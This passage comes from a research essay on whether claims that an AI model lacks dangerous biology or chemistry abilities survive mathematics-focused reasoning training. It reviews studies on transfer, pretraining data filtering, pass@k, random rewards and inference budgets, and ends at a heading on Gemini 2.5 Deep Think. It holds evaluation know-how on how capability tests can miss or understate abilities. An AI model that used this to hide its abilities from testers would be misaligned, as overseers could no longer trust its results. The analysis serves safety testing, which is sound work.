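A researcher could run the missing comparison on a small model with modest computing resources. Cheng and colleagues report that their full training runs, on all 92,000 problems, took about three days each on 20 machines. The experiment would need the usual care over refusals and elicitation, and a dangerous-capability test hard enough to be relevant but not so hard that both versions of the model score zero. The result would apply only to that model, so a company with a larger one would still have to run the comparison itself.

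## Whether missing specialist knowledge protects the claim

A developer could accept that reasoning training spreads from one subject to another and still argue that it stops short of dangerous biology or chemistry. Serious work in those fields requires specialist facts and laboratory know-how, which mathematics problems don't teach. The health-care exam scores in the previous section fit this view, since mathematics training barely changed them. This is the strongest defence of the carry-over argument's third premise.

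Reasoning training is also unlikely to supply missing specialist knowledge. A model learns nothing from reinforcement learning on a problem if all its attempts fail, and a model that has never read which reagent a procedure needs will probably fail every time. Mathematics training doesn't include such problems at all. Practical know-how is even harder to learn, because people pass on much of it by demonstration (what a failing cell culture looks like, say, or when to give up on a batch), so pretraining text contains little of it.

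### How missing facts can cap a score

Suppose that every question in a test requires some facts and some reasoning. Write $k$ for the share of questions for which the model can get hold of all the necessary facts, and $r$ for the share of those questions that it then reasons through correctly. Leaving lucky guesses aside, its score is

$$s = k\,r.$$

Mathematics training may raise $r$, but if it does not change $k$, the score $s$ can never rise above $k$. Better reasoning therefore cannot invalidate the inability claim as long as $k < T$, where $T$ is the capability threshold. An ordinary test result establishes only the weaker condition that $s < T$.

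Testers could estimate $k$ by repeating the test with the necessary facts printed above each question. The new score would approximate $r$, and dividing the old score by it would give $k$. Larch, the hypothetical model of the first section, scored 38% in March against a threshold of 60%. If it scored 90% with the facts supplied, $k$ would be about 42%, so even perfect reasoning would leave it well short of the threshold. If it scored only 50%, $k$ would be 76%, and mathematics training that raised $r$ from 50% to 80% would bring the score to 61%, just above the threshold. The estimate assumes that Larch reasons equally well about material it knows and material it has just been given, which is unlikely to be exactly true. Even so, a developer who relies on missing knowledge without any such measurement is guessing the value of $k$, on which the defence depends.

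### Fields that mathematics and code training did not improve

The most direct evidence for the defence comes from *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), which examined whether gains from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards extend to subjects outside the training data. The paper sorts 16 public tests into mathematics, code and "knowledge-intensive reasoning". The last group contains two medical tests (PubMedQA and MedQA), one law test (LegalBench), one finance test (FinBench), and TabFact, in which the model checks statements against a table.

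An observational study compared 18 openly available models with the models they were built from. It included only models whose makers had disclosed which subjects the reinforcement learning covered. On average, accuracy rose by 2.9 percentage points on tests in subjects a model had practised and fell by 3.2 points on the rest. Models that had practised mathematics, code or both gained 11.1 points in mathematics and 5.8 in code, and lost 0.3 on the knowledge-intensive tests.

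Some individual test scores changed much more than these averages. Hu and colleagues weight each test by its number of questions, so a long test in one field can outweigh a short one in another. Absolute Zero Reasoner, a 7-billion-weight model that had practised code, fell from 61.7% to 17.5% on LegalBench and rose from 22.8% to 76.1% on TabFact. Its starting model was built for programming but scored 0.5% on a set of easy Python exercises, so its other starting scores are also poor measures of ability.

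The single-domain study is cleaner. Hu and colleagues started with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion weights that had already learned to write out long reasoning. They trained separate copies on mathematics, programming and other subjects, using 40,000 problems for each, and removed questions of pure fact recall from the last set. The table gives the scores, in per cent, on the knowledge-intensive tests.

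| Test | Before training | After mathematics | After code | After other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA (medical research) | 61.6 | 63.6 | 66.2 | 63.6 |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 26.1 | 23.3 | 22.2 | 22.1 |
| TabFact (checking tables) | 66.8 | 67.8 | 66.4 | 65.8 |
| LegalBench (law) | 58.6 | 58.5 | 59.1 | 58.4 |
| FinBench (finance) | 52.0 | 44.7 | 47.2 | 41.4 |

The largest rise in the table is 4.6 points. If a dangerous-biology test behaved like these, an update in mathematics would leave most of Larch's 22-point margin intact. Longer mathematics training did not increase transfer to other subjects, at least for this small model. As Hu and colleagues extended the training from 100 steps to 1,200, the average gain on mathematics tests grew from 1.7 to 4.7 points, while the average on all other tests, including code, fell from 0.3 points below the starting model to 1.5 below.

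Hu and colleagues explain the pattern by the kind of reasoning each subject requires. They had one commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, solve 1,470 of the test problems and another, GPT-4o, label each step of the solutions as planning, setting up, carrying out a calculation, checking and so on. They then compared the mix of steps in different subjects with the Jeffreys divergence,

$$J(P,Q) = \sum_i (p_i - q_i)\,\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i},$$

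where $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the shares of step type $i$ in the two subjects. It is zero when the mixes are identical. Mathematics and code came out 0.18 apart, mathematics and the knowledge-intensive tests 0.29, and code and the knowledge-intensive tests 0.69. Solutions to mathematics and code problems contained more planning, and solutions to the knowledge-intensive ones more setting-up, which includes recalling background.

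This explanation gives only limited reassurance about biology. The knowledge-intensive tests were on average 0.19 apart from one another, about as far as mathematics is from code, so a null result in law is weak evidence about a different specialist field. The copy trained on "other subjects" lost 4 points on the medical exams and more than 10 in finance, which also suggests that these tests have no single skill in common. Finding the fault in a laboratory procedure takes planning, calculation and checking as well as recall, so it may be closer to mathematics than a question about contract law is.

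The same study includes an exception: when Hu and colleagues repeated the mathematics training on a different model, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, its MedQA score rose from 20.1% to 53.5% and its TabFact score rose by 11 points. They count this run as further evidence of weak generalisation, because the gap between the gains in mathematics and the gains elsewhere was 5.1 points, close to the 4.9 for the first model. The gap is a sensible measure of how specialised the training was, but a safety claim depends only on the change outside mathematics, which was an average rise of 1.4 points for Llama and a fall of 1.8 for the first model.

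Forty thousand mathematics problems cannot have taught Llama medicine, so the knowledge behind the 53.5% must have been in the model already, and the first test failed to elicit it. The original score of 20.1% is about what guessing would earn on questions with five answer choices. The original model may have been giving answers that the marking program could not read, or answering without working the problems through. Treating that score as a measure of the model's medical knowledge would have underestimated it by more than 30 points. A low score alone does not rule out this kind of error, and a developer has to rule it out before saying that missing knowledge protects a claim.

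### Recalling medicine and reading about it

The two medical tests help to separate knowledge from reasoning. In its usual form, PubMedQA gives the model the abstract of a research paper and asks a yes-or-no question about it. MedQA uses questions from medical licensing exams, which describe a patient but require the model to remember the relevant medicine. In the single-domain study, after all three kinds of training, PubMedQA scores rose by 2.0 to 4.6 points and MedQA scores fell by 2.8 to 4.0. This is roughly what the defence predicts, since reasoning practice helped the model a little with information on the page and did not help with information it had to remember.

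The evidence is thin, though. Hu and colleagues trained the same model on mathematics a second time to follow its progress over a longer run. After one pass through the data, where the first run had stopped, the second copy scored 30.8% on MedQA, above the starting score of 26.1%, whereas the first copy had fallen below it. The two copies also differed by 14 points on MATH500, a mathematics test. The small rise on PubMedQA appeared in both runs, but the fall on MedQA appeared only in the first, so it is safer to say that mathematics training left medical recall roughly where it was.

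The observational study supports the same conclusion. Of the 14 models trained on mathematics, code or both, 11 changed by less than 5 points on MedQA, and across all 14, scores rose as often as they fell. Two of the three large changes involve scores of 2.5% and 5.2%, far below chance, which suggests that the answers were unreadable rather than that the models lost or gained medical knowledge.

Model size made far more difference than further training. Three of the starting models are Alibaba's Qwen models that DeepSeek trained to imitate its reasoning model R1. With 1.5, 7 and 14 billion weights, they scored 26.1%, 32.4% and 78.1% on MedQA, respectively. Further reinforcement learning on mathematics or code changed none of their scores by more than 3 points. Larger models can store more of their pretraining data. The three models' pretraining data also differed, but the comparison is consistent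 with the view that models learn facts mainly in pretraining and gain few from later practice in another subject.

That supports the defence but also narrows it. Mathematics training is unlikely to fill in medical facts that a model lacks, but a large model may lack few of them. On a test such as MedQA, the 14-billion-weight model would have a $k$ of at least 70% or so even after allowing for guesses, and a developer could not blame missing knowledge if it failed a question in a neighbouring field. A company's most capable model is far larger still. For such a model, the developer has to show that the particular knowledge is missing, because the general difficulty of the subject is now weak evidence of that.

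### Models that never read the material

A developer could also make sure that the knowledge is missing, as O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did in *Deep Ignorance*. They pretrained several models, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. They trained some on the ordinary data and others on data from which they had removed text about dual-use biology, meaning biology that could serve medicine or weapons.

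An automatic filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of 6,178. The stricter version discarded every flagged document, removing 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.4% in a shorter final stage that gave more weight to science and instructions. In the looser version, a small language model reviewed the flagged documents from the final stage and restored those it judged harmless. Even the most compute-intensive filtering tested added less than 1% to the computation used for training.

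O'Brien and colleagues measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a public set of four-choice questions that experts wrote as a harmless stand-in for knowledge relevant to biological threats. A model that always picks the longest answer scores 46% on this test, so they used two harder versions. One keeps only the 868 questions that three other models could not answer from the choices alone. The other hides the choices and compares the probability the model assigns to each answer separately. Guessing gives 25% on both. MMLU, in the last column, is a broad test of school and university subjects.

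| Pretraining data | Harder multiple choice (%) | Choices hidden (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 |
| Strict filter in both stages | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 |
| Strict filter, then looser filter in the final stage | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 |

Filtering reduced the models to guessing level when the choices were hidden and barely affected their general knowledge. The filtered models scored only 8 to 9 points below the unfiltered model on multiple choice, and 10 to 12 points below it with the choices hidden, largely because the unfiltered model had little relevant knowledge to begin with. O'Brien and colleagues had stopped improving it once it answered half of the original WMDP-Bio questions correctly, and used the rest of their computing budget on the filtered models.

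The gap also lasted, which matters more for the carry-over argument. O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models further on biology papers of the kind they had filtered out, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, and the models still resisted relearning the missing knowledge. They report that this is more than ten times as much training as earlier safeguards had withstood. The same amount of further training on ordinary encyclopedia articles did not improve the filtered models' biology scores. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing that a claim left unchanged after an update still holds, because it measured the scores both before and after. They also found that knowledge a developer suppresses after pretraining, by contrast, can return even when the further training is unrelated to it.

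Training on an encyclopedia differs greatly from a reasoning update, however, because it used the same next-token method as pretraining and gave the models no practice in working through problems. O'Brien and colleagues tested three kinds of tampering, none of which was reinforcement learning on mathematics or code. They also did not train the models to follow instructions, because their tests did not require it. A developer therefore cannot learn from their results what reasoning training would do to a model that lacks the facts.

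The models are public, so another group could give a filtered copy and an unfiltered copy the same mathematics training and repeat the biology tests on both. If $k$ is what limits the filtered copy, the unfiltered copy should gain more. The group would need to run the tests both with the answer choices hidden and as multiple choice. Hiding the choices removes the problem of badly formatted answers but leaves the model no room to reason before answering. Multiple choice allows reasoning but also rewards skill at eliminating wrong answers.

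O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered models on biology text that another model had deliberately rewritten to be wrong. They expected the models' scores to fall further, but the scores often rose. They suspect that the text, though false, was enough like real biology to help the models exploit patterns in the questions. Mathematics training could produce a similar rise by making a model better at ruling out implausible answers, and a developer would have to find out whether the rise reflected any real ability.

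Few developers could rely on filtering. O'Brien and colleagues found that several large companies had mentioned filtering harmful material from their pretraining data, but none had said precisely what or how much it removed, or how it checked the result. They also note that Anthropic and OpenAI had already, as a precaution, put some of their 2025 models under the stricter safeguards meant for models that might help someone make biological weapons. A company that takes this precaution is no longer relying on the model's lack of knowledge. If a company filtered its data and published the tests, the missing-knowledge defence would be much stronger, because it would rest on a measured property of the model instead of the subject of its last training update.

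### What the model can look up

So far $k$ has meant what the model remembers, but a model in use can also read whatever its tools and its user provide. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 new questions written from the abstracts of biology papers, asking each question once without the abstract and once with it. The filtered models did well when given the abstract, so filtering had removed the facts from memory but not the ability to use them. Some safeguards applied after pretraining interfered with that ability, and combining them with filtering helped, but no combination withstood every attack the researchers tried.

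Developers increasingly train models to use tools, and that skill, too, can spread between subjects. In *Can Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning Generalize Across Diverse Domains?*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion weights on mathematics problems only, using a code interpreter, which runs programs the model writes and returns the output. The reward was +1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one, plus +1 for a properly formed call to the tool, 0 for a call with minor faults and −1 for a useless attempt.

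They then tested the models on GPQA, a graduate science test; TheoremQA, which requires applying theorems from several sciences; and held-out questions from WebInstruct, which covers physics, biology, business and philosophy as well as mathematics. The table shows the scores in per cent.

| Model | GPQA | TheoremQA | WebInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights, no tool | 32.4 | 41.4 | 60.4 |
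| The same model with the tool, untrained in its use | 28.5 | 35.2 | 52.3 |
| 7 billion weights, after tool training on mathematics | 35.6 | 50.3 | 73.6 |
| 32 billion weights, no tool | 38.6 | 48.2 | 68.5 |
| The same model with the tool, untrained in its use | 35.1 | 42.8 | 61.9 |
| 32 billion weights, after tool training on mathematics | 46.4 | 57.4 | 82.3 |

The untrained models did worse with the tool than without it, but after mathematics training the same tool helped them in other subjects. On WebInstruct, the larger model went from 7 points below its tool-free score to 14 points above it. Chen and colleagues report that accuracy rose in each of the five subjects they examined separately, including biology and philosophy. They report that the trained model's accuracy in biology was about 81%, but other figures in the same discussion disagree with their results table, so the table's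 averages are safer to rely on.

Chen and colleagues started the training from base models but compared the results with versions that Alibaba had already taught to follow instructions, so some of the difference may come from the starting point. When they removed the two-part reward, the smaller model scored 60.2% on WebInstruct, almost the same as the comparison model scored without a tool. Much of the benefit therefore seems to have come from learning to call the tool in the correct format and continue from its output. They conclude that the model learned how to use tools and not facts about particular subjects, and the results in the table are consistent with this.

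That conclusion may not support the missing-knowledge defence, even though the model gained no biology, because Chen and colleagues tested a code interpreter, which supplies calculation, and not a search engine, which supplies facts. If the habits they describe (deciding when to call a tool, reading the output, trying again) carry over from one tool to another, mathematics training with a code interpreter could make a model better at finding biology it never learned. $k$ would then rise although the training data contained no biology.

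The claim about Larch could fail in this way. Larch's testers gave it search tools in March, so its $k$ depended on how well it searched as well as on what it remembered. If it searched badly, as the untrained Qwen models used their code interpreter badly, then its 38% score reflected poor tool use. An update that taught better tool use on mathematics problems could then raise the score without adding any biological facts to the training data. The testers might have anticipated this if they had also tested Larch with the relevant documents provided.

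O'Brien and colleagues raise the objection that search is no cause for worry when dangerous information is easy to find, because a person could search for it directly and a model that merely fetches it adds little. This is a fair point about models that only fetch, but it is weaker when the hard part is understanding the documents, noticing that two of them conflict, or working out which applies to the case at hand. Reasoning training is designed to improve those abilities. A person who could find ten papers but not understand them would get more from the updated model than from the old one, even though every fact was already public.

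The claim is safer if it rests on the model lacking know-how that nobody has written down, because no search will return it. None of the tests above measures such know-how. Multiple-choice questions can show whether a model recognises the right answer, so a claim that depends on missing know-how needs evidence from people attempting practical work with the model's help. That evidence could well still hold after the model is trained further in mathematics, provided that the people failed because they lacked laboratory skill and not because the model's advice was badly reasoned.

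A developer that bases an inability claim on missing knowledge should therefore specify what access to tools and documents the claim assumes. For Larch, the developer could report separate scores from memory alone, with search, and with the relevant papers supplied, and say which score the claim relies on. If the claim assumes that the model has no search tool, it no longer applies once the model is given one, even if the weights haven't changed. If the claim assumes search, as Larch's does, training in the use of any tool should count as training that could affect it, even when all the problems are mathematical. Release notes that list only training subjects would miss both cases.

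## New ability or better use of what the model already knew

The carry-over argument also depends on its first premise, that the developer measured the model with adequate elicitation before the update. Gains after reasoning training cast doubt on this premise. The training may have added an ability, or it may have taught the model to use knowledge and methods it had already picked up in pretraining. If it only taught better use, the model already had the ability when the developer published the claim, and the tests missed it.

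### Giving the untrained model more attempts

Researchers can separate the two explanations by letting the old version try each problem many times. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is

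$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

A model with a success rate of $p = 2\%$ per attempt has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts. Training that raised $p$ to 40% would add 38 percentage points to its score at one attempt but less than one point at 256. If $p$ is zero, extra attempts don't help, and only a new ability can raise the score.

In one experiment, Yue and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition mathematics problems. They tested it on 821 other problems from the same collection and on MATH500. The table gives the scores in per cent.

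| Training steps | Competition problems, 1 attempt | Competition problems, 256 attempts | MATH500, 1 attempt | MATH500, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

After training, the model's score on the competition problems nearly tripled when it had one attempt. With 256 attempts, that score fell by 5 points, and the MATH500 score stayed within about a point of its value before training. Yue and colleagues found a similar pattern in models that other groups had trained, in programming and in mathematics problems with pictures. The trained model did better when both had few attempts, and the original model caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts. One trained model solved 19 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, while its original model solved those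 19 and four more.

With so many attempts, a model might reach the right number by luck. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the untrained model's solutions to the 25 hardest school word problems it had solved, and found valid reasoning for 24 of them.

These results show that a single-attempt test can badly understate what a model can do, but they also partly support the developer. If reinforcement learning only makes a model more reliable at what it could already do occasionally, its score at 256 attempts before the update is an upper limit on its score afterwards. A developer who had measured that score and found it below the threshold would have a good reason to keep the old result.

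Yue and colleagues trained and tested within the same subject, so they did not measure how mathematics training affects the limit in biology. The limit also does not hold for some kinds of training. When DeepSeek trained a Qwen mathematics model on solutions written by its much stronger model R1, the trained version beat its starting model at every number of attempts. A company that uses a large model's solutions to train a smaller one could therefore add abilities that the smaller model lacked.

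Pass@k is also useless for multiple-choice biology tests, because ten random guesses at a four-choice question include the right answer 94% of the time. It reflects a real danger only where the attacker can recognise success. An intruder can quickly learn whether an exploit works, and so can try 256 of them. Someone with 256 different laboratory protocols, one of which is right, would still have a great deal of work to do to find it.

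### One training problem and random rewards

If training mostly brings out ability the model already has, it should need very little data. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small base model for mathematics, on a single problem, copied to fill each training batch. The model's MATH500 score rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same as after training on a set of 1,209 problems that included this one.

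One of the training problems that worked well asks for the speed of wind on a sail, which comes down to the cube root of 2048. The model could almost solve it before training. More than half of its attempts gave 12.7, which is correct to one decimal place, although the training data listed the answer as 12.8. After training on this problem, the model's scores rose in every branch of mathematics on the test. A single problem about wind cannot teach number theory or geometry, so the model must have learned that mathematics earlier.

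Wang and colleagues also tried the training without any reward, keeping only an entropy term, which encourages the model to vary its output. The MATH500 score still rose to 63.4%. The full method reached 74.8% in the same comparison, so about 27 of the 39 points came without any feedback on whether the model's answers were right. Part of the gain came from better answer formatting, as in the base-model experiments described earlier. Models that had already been through more training gained less. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had learned long reasoning from R1, rose by 7 points, and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by 5.

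The effect reached slightly beyond mathematics. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, training on one geometry problem raised the score from 48.0% to 55.8%, while training on all 1,209 problems lowered it to 42.2%. On the harder ARC-Challenge, the score rose only from 30.2% to 33.4%. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports larger effects from the same approach, with significant improvements in physics, chemistry and biology after training on one carefully chosen mathematics problem.

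Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so they are a sharper test of whether training adds new ability. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B at random, and its MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers. According to Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, the model already reasoned by writing code in about 65% of its answers before training. That share rose to over 90%, and accuracy rose with it.

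A limit built into GRPO may explain how random rewards can strengthen a habit. GRPO limits how far each update can move a token's probability, typically to within 20% of its old value. Inside that range, the upward and downward pushes from random rewards cancel out. Below the range, the average push is upwards, and above it, the average push is downwards. But a token with a probability of 0.85 would have to exceed 1.02 for the average push to be downwards, which is impossible, so tokens that were already likely tend to become likelier.

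Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, accept this mechanism but argue that it strengthened memory. When they gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases. Llama3.1-8B did so in 3.8%. On LiveMathBench, a test newer than the model, Qwen's figure was zero. The MATH-500 problems, and probably their solutions, had leaked into the pretraining text.

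Wu and colleagues then generated arithmetic problems that the model could not have seen, with 5 or 10 steps each, and repeated the training. Random rewards gave at most small and unstable gains, which shrank as the problems got longer. Rewards based on how close the answer was to the true value gave steady gains, and with them Qwen beat the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. They regard this as progress beyond the model's old limit. However, 16 attempts is a weak test, because in the experiments by Yue and colleagues the untrained model often needed more than a hundred to catch up with the trained one. Llama did not pass even this test with correct rewards.

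*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the evidence, lists three competing explanations: the strengthened code habit, the leaked problems, and the general strength of the starting model. It does not choose between them because the experiments used different prompts, settings and models. The effect of prompts matters more for safety testing. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the group behind the random-reward experiment reports that changing the prompt raised Qwen's MATH-500 score by 19.4% without further training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that researchers who claim better reasoning should at least beat the original model with a good prompt. Safety testers should likewise try good prompts before claiming that a model cannot do something.

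Leaked test questions can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. If a public set of biology questions was in the pretraining text, an update might raise the score by making the model better at recalling the answers, which would be of little use to an attacker. The score could then cross the threshold even though the model still lacked the dangerous ability.

### Learning to combine skills

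Other researchers argue that reinforcement learning does add abilities, by teaching a model to combine skills it previously had only separately. In a controlled, artificial setting that Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, a model that could already compute two functions separately learned to apply one to the result of the other, which they count as a new skill. According to a summary posted with the paper, reinforcement learning taught this skill and supervised fine-tuning did not. The summary also reports that the gap between the models under pass@k shrank on easy problems and widened on hard ones, which would explain why tests with many easy problems suggest that nothing new has appeared.

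*Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of math problems in which the second problem required the answer to the first. On test problems that chained three together, a model with 4 billion weights scored 69.4% after this training, compared with 40.3% after ordinary training on single problems. For a model with 30 billion weights, the figures were 78.4% and 58.5%. These scores are averages over eight attempts, so they do not show whether the model with ordinary training would have caught up if given hundreds of attempts.

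*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studied Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. Trained models solved puzzles with more numbers than they had practised on and with new arrangements of the steps, though some arrangements remained difficult.

Two other studies found tighter limits. In *OMEGA* (2025), models improved strongly on separate mathematical skills but often not on problems that combined them, and training did not improve performance on problems that needed both greatest common divisors and polynomial roots. Accuracy on most problems that required a different strategy stayed near zero. *Select and Improve* (2026) tested chains of algebra problems. If earlier supervised fine-tuning had included two-part chains, reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five parts. Without those examples,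 reinforcement learning produced no gains, even though the model could solve every part separately.

The evidence suggests that reinforcement learning can lengthen the chains of steps a model manages, at least if the model has some experience of chaining, but is much less likely to produce a method from nothing. This is still a concern for developers because many dangerous tasks are chains of steps. A model might know each step in a laboratory procedure but fail to carry its results from one to the next. These experiments used mathematics and artificial problems, so they do not settle whether practice at long chains of code would help with long chains in biology.

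### What each explanation means for the old claim

Suppose somebody retests Larch in May and the new version scores 64% on the biology questions, above the 60% threshold. The March version scored 38%. The developer can investigate by testing the March weights harder, with better prompts, more fine-tuning and more attempts.

If the March version now also reaches 64%, the training only brought out ability the model already had. The inability claim was false when the developer published it, and the March test missed this because it didn't draw out the model's full ability. Users have had access to a dangerous ability for two months, and anyone who copied the March weights still does. The developer also has to doubt every other claim that rests on the same testing methods, such as one about chemistry.

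If the March version stays close to 38% whatever the testers do, the update added ability. The claim was true in March and stopped being true when the developer released the May version. The new version needs stronger safeguards, but the old version and the old methods are sound.

The result could also fall in between. If the March version reached 52%, the original test missed 14 points and the update added 12. The March claim would still have been true, but with a safety margin of 8 points instead of the 22 the developer believed it had.

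None of these results supports the old claim for the May version. If the score crossed the threshold because mathematics training improved the use of existing knowledge, the first premise of the carry-over argument was false. A developer therefore can't show that the update is harmless by saying that the training "only" had this effect.

### Why fine-tuning on the proxy tasks is a partial safeguard

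Clymer and colleagues require that a model fail the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning. This is a good defence against under-elicitation, because fine-tuning gives the model practice in applying what it knows to this kind of question. If a single mathematics problem or a different prompt can add around 20 points or more, a tester who trains the model directly on the proxy tasks should get most of those easy gains before recording the score.

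The experiments of Yue and colleagues support the view that reinforcement learning mostly strengthens what a model already does, but they also suggest that it could be useful in testing. A model that succeeds at a proxy task once in 50 attempts has the ability, and reinforcement learning can efficiently reveal it. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proposes measuring ability by training with random rewards, since any gain must come from what the model could already do with the information in front of it. A tester could run this training on the proxy tasks to estimate how much ability an ordinary test had missed.

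Fine-tuning gives less protection against ability that a later update adds. If a model lacks facts, and direct practice on biology questions could not bring it to 60%, as with Larch, then indirect practice on mathematics is unlikely to. This argument is weaker when the model lacks the capacity for long and careful reasoning, because a tester might have a few hundred worked examples, while the May update contained 400,000 problems. The training method may also matter if supervised fine-tuning fails to teach models to combine skills, though the two-part examples in *Select and Improve* suggest that it sometimes helps them begin to do so.

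Fine-tuning on the same biology examples might also make the May version more capable than it made the March version, because the May version reasons better. An attacker with access to fine-tuning would use the May version, so the developer needs to repeat the fine-tuning on it.

### Ability at a given budget

How much effort testers need to make depends on how much an attacker could spend. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, made this point in February 2026, during a dispute over safety testing for an upgrade of Deep Think, Google's costly reasoning mode. In *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him saying that "intelligence is a function of inference compute", where inference compute is the computation a model uses while answering. Brown noted that companies wrote most of their safety frameworks around 2023, before models could make good use of long reasoning.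 The same model can now perform very differently on hard tests depending on whether it uses its lowest or highest reasoning setting. Anyone willing to build the software and pay for it could also surpass Deep Think.

Brown therefore wanted developers to report what a model achieves for a stated sum, such as $1,000 of computation with a really good scaffold. ARC Prize, which runs a series of abstract puzzle tests, already does something similar. It reported that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77% on ARC-AGI-2 at 96 cents a task. Brown argued that if developers had tested the underlying model with a large budget from the start, releasing Deep Think would have changed little except to make good scaffolds easier for casual users to get.

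In symbols, a model has no single score $s$ but a score $s(B)$ for each budget $B$. The inability claim should then state that

$$s(B) < T \quad \text{for every } B \le B_{\max},$$

where $B_{\max}$ is the most that the attacker in question could spend.

Mowshowitz replied that the exception Brown allowed for is a large one, because much of the difficulty of using $1,000 of computation well is working out how to do it. A company that turns the method into a product removes that difficulty, and a malicious user who could not have built the scaffold can now buy the result. Google should have tested the earlier model with a similar scaffold if outsiders could have built one as good, and tested its own scaffold separately if they could not. The example both men were discussing turned out to be wrong, because the upgraded Deep Think ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro and not on the older Gemini 3 Pro, but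 their arguments do not depend on the example.

Who is right depends on the attacker. A well-funded group with skilled programmers can build its own scaffold, so packaging adds little and Brown's budget is nearly all that matters. The template by Goemans and colleagues concerns a person with no security training, for whom packaging may matter more than price. A claim about novices therefore has to cover both the products they can buy and the computation they can afford.

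Reasoning training can increase danger without adding any ability, because it can reduce the number of attempts a model needs. In the experiment by Yue and colleagues, 150 steps of training left the score at 256 attempts almost unchanged but raised the score at one attempt from 10.2% to 25.1%. Someone who can pay for only a few attempts, or who cannot tell which of 256 answers is correct, gets much more from the trained model. Similarly, if the price of computation halves, $1,000 buys twice as many attempts, so a claim about what a model cannot do for $1,000 can become false even if the developer doesn't change the weights.

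### What the test record should contain

An inability result is easier to reuse or reject if the testers record the conditions that produced it. The invented entries in the table show what an adequate record for Larch's March test might contain.

| Condition | Entry for Larch | When the developer must test again |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Search engine, 20 searches per question; no code interpreter | The product gains a new tool, or training improves tool use |
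| Budget | $40 of computation per question at March prices, with the number of tokens | Prices fall, or users get a longer reasoning mode |
| Fine-tuning | 600 worked biology examples, with refusals removed | The weights change, or attackers could afford much more fine-tuning |
| Attempts | 64 per question, with scores at 1, 8 and 64 | An attacker could make and check many more |

The record should also state how the testers turned several attempts into one score. Counting a question as solved if any attempt succeeds is appropriate when the attacker could check answers, and taking the most common answer is appropriate when the attacker could not. Scores at several numbers of attempts are more informative than one, because a score still climbing at 64 attempts means the testers have not found the model's limit. The developer should keep the March weights, since without them nobody can later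 determine whether an update added an ability or the first test missed it.

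## Biology and chemistry after mathematics-focused training: Gemini 2.5 Deep Think

Most evidence on transfer so far comes from small, openly available models. The closest published case for a large commercial model is Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which Google DeepMind released in August 2025 and which belongs to the same family as Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company described some of the model's extra training, which was heavily focused on mathematics, and then ran its full set of dangerous-capability tests on the model. Deep Think reached the company's alert threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, in the company's judgment, whereas it had judged Gemini 2.5 Pro to be below that threshold.

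### The update and the gains it produced

According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), the extra training used new reinforcement learning techniques and more "multi-step reasoning, problem-solving and theorem-proving data". The company also gave the model access to a curated collection of high-quality solutions to mathematics problems, but does not explain whether the model trained on them or could consult them while answering.

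When answering a question, Deep Think also follows several lines of thought at once and combines them, which takes extra computation. The Decoder's *Google upgrades Gemini with Deep Think and flags early warning risks* reports that the public model is a faster variant of one that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a competition for school students, after working on the problems for hours.

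The company compared the two models, without tools, on four tests. The table gives the scores in per cent.

| Test | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 88.0 | 99.2 |
| IMO 2025 (olympiad mathematics) | 31.6 | 60.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 74.2 | 87.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects) | 21.6 | 34.8 |

The 13-point gain on Humanity's Last Exam is the only result here that covers subjects other than mathematics and code. It is hard to interpret because the exam also includes mathematics questions and the company gives no breakdown by subject.

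"Problem-solving" data could also include science problems, and the company does not list the subjects or their shares, so the training may have directly affected the claim about biology. Still, a developer could have made the carry-over argument here, since the company's description of the training does not mention biology or chemistry.

### What the biology and chemistry tests found

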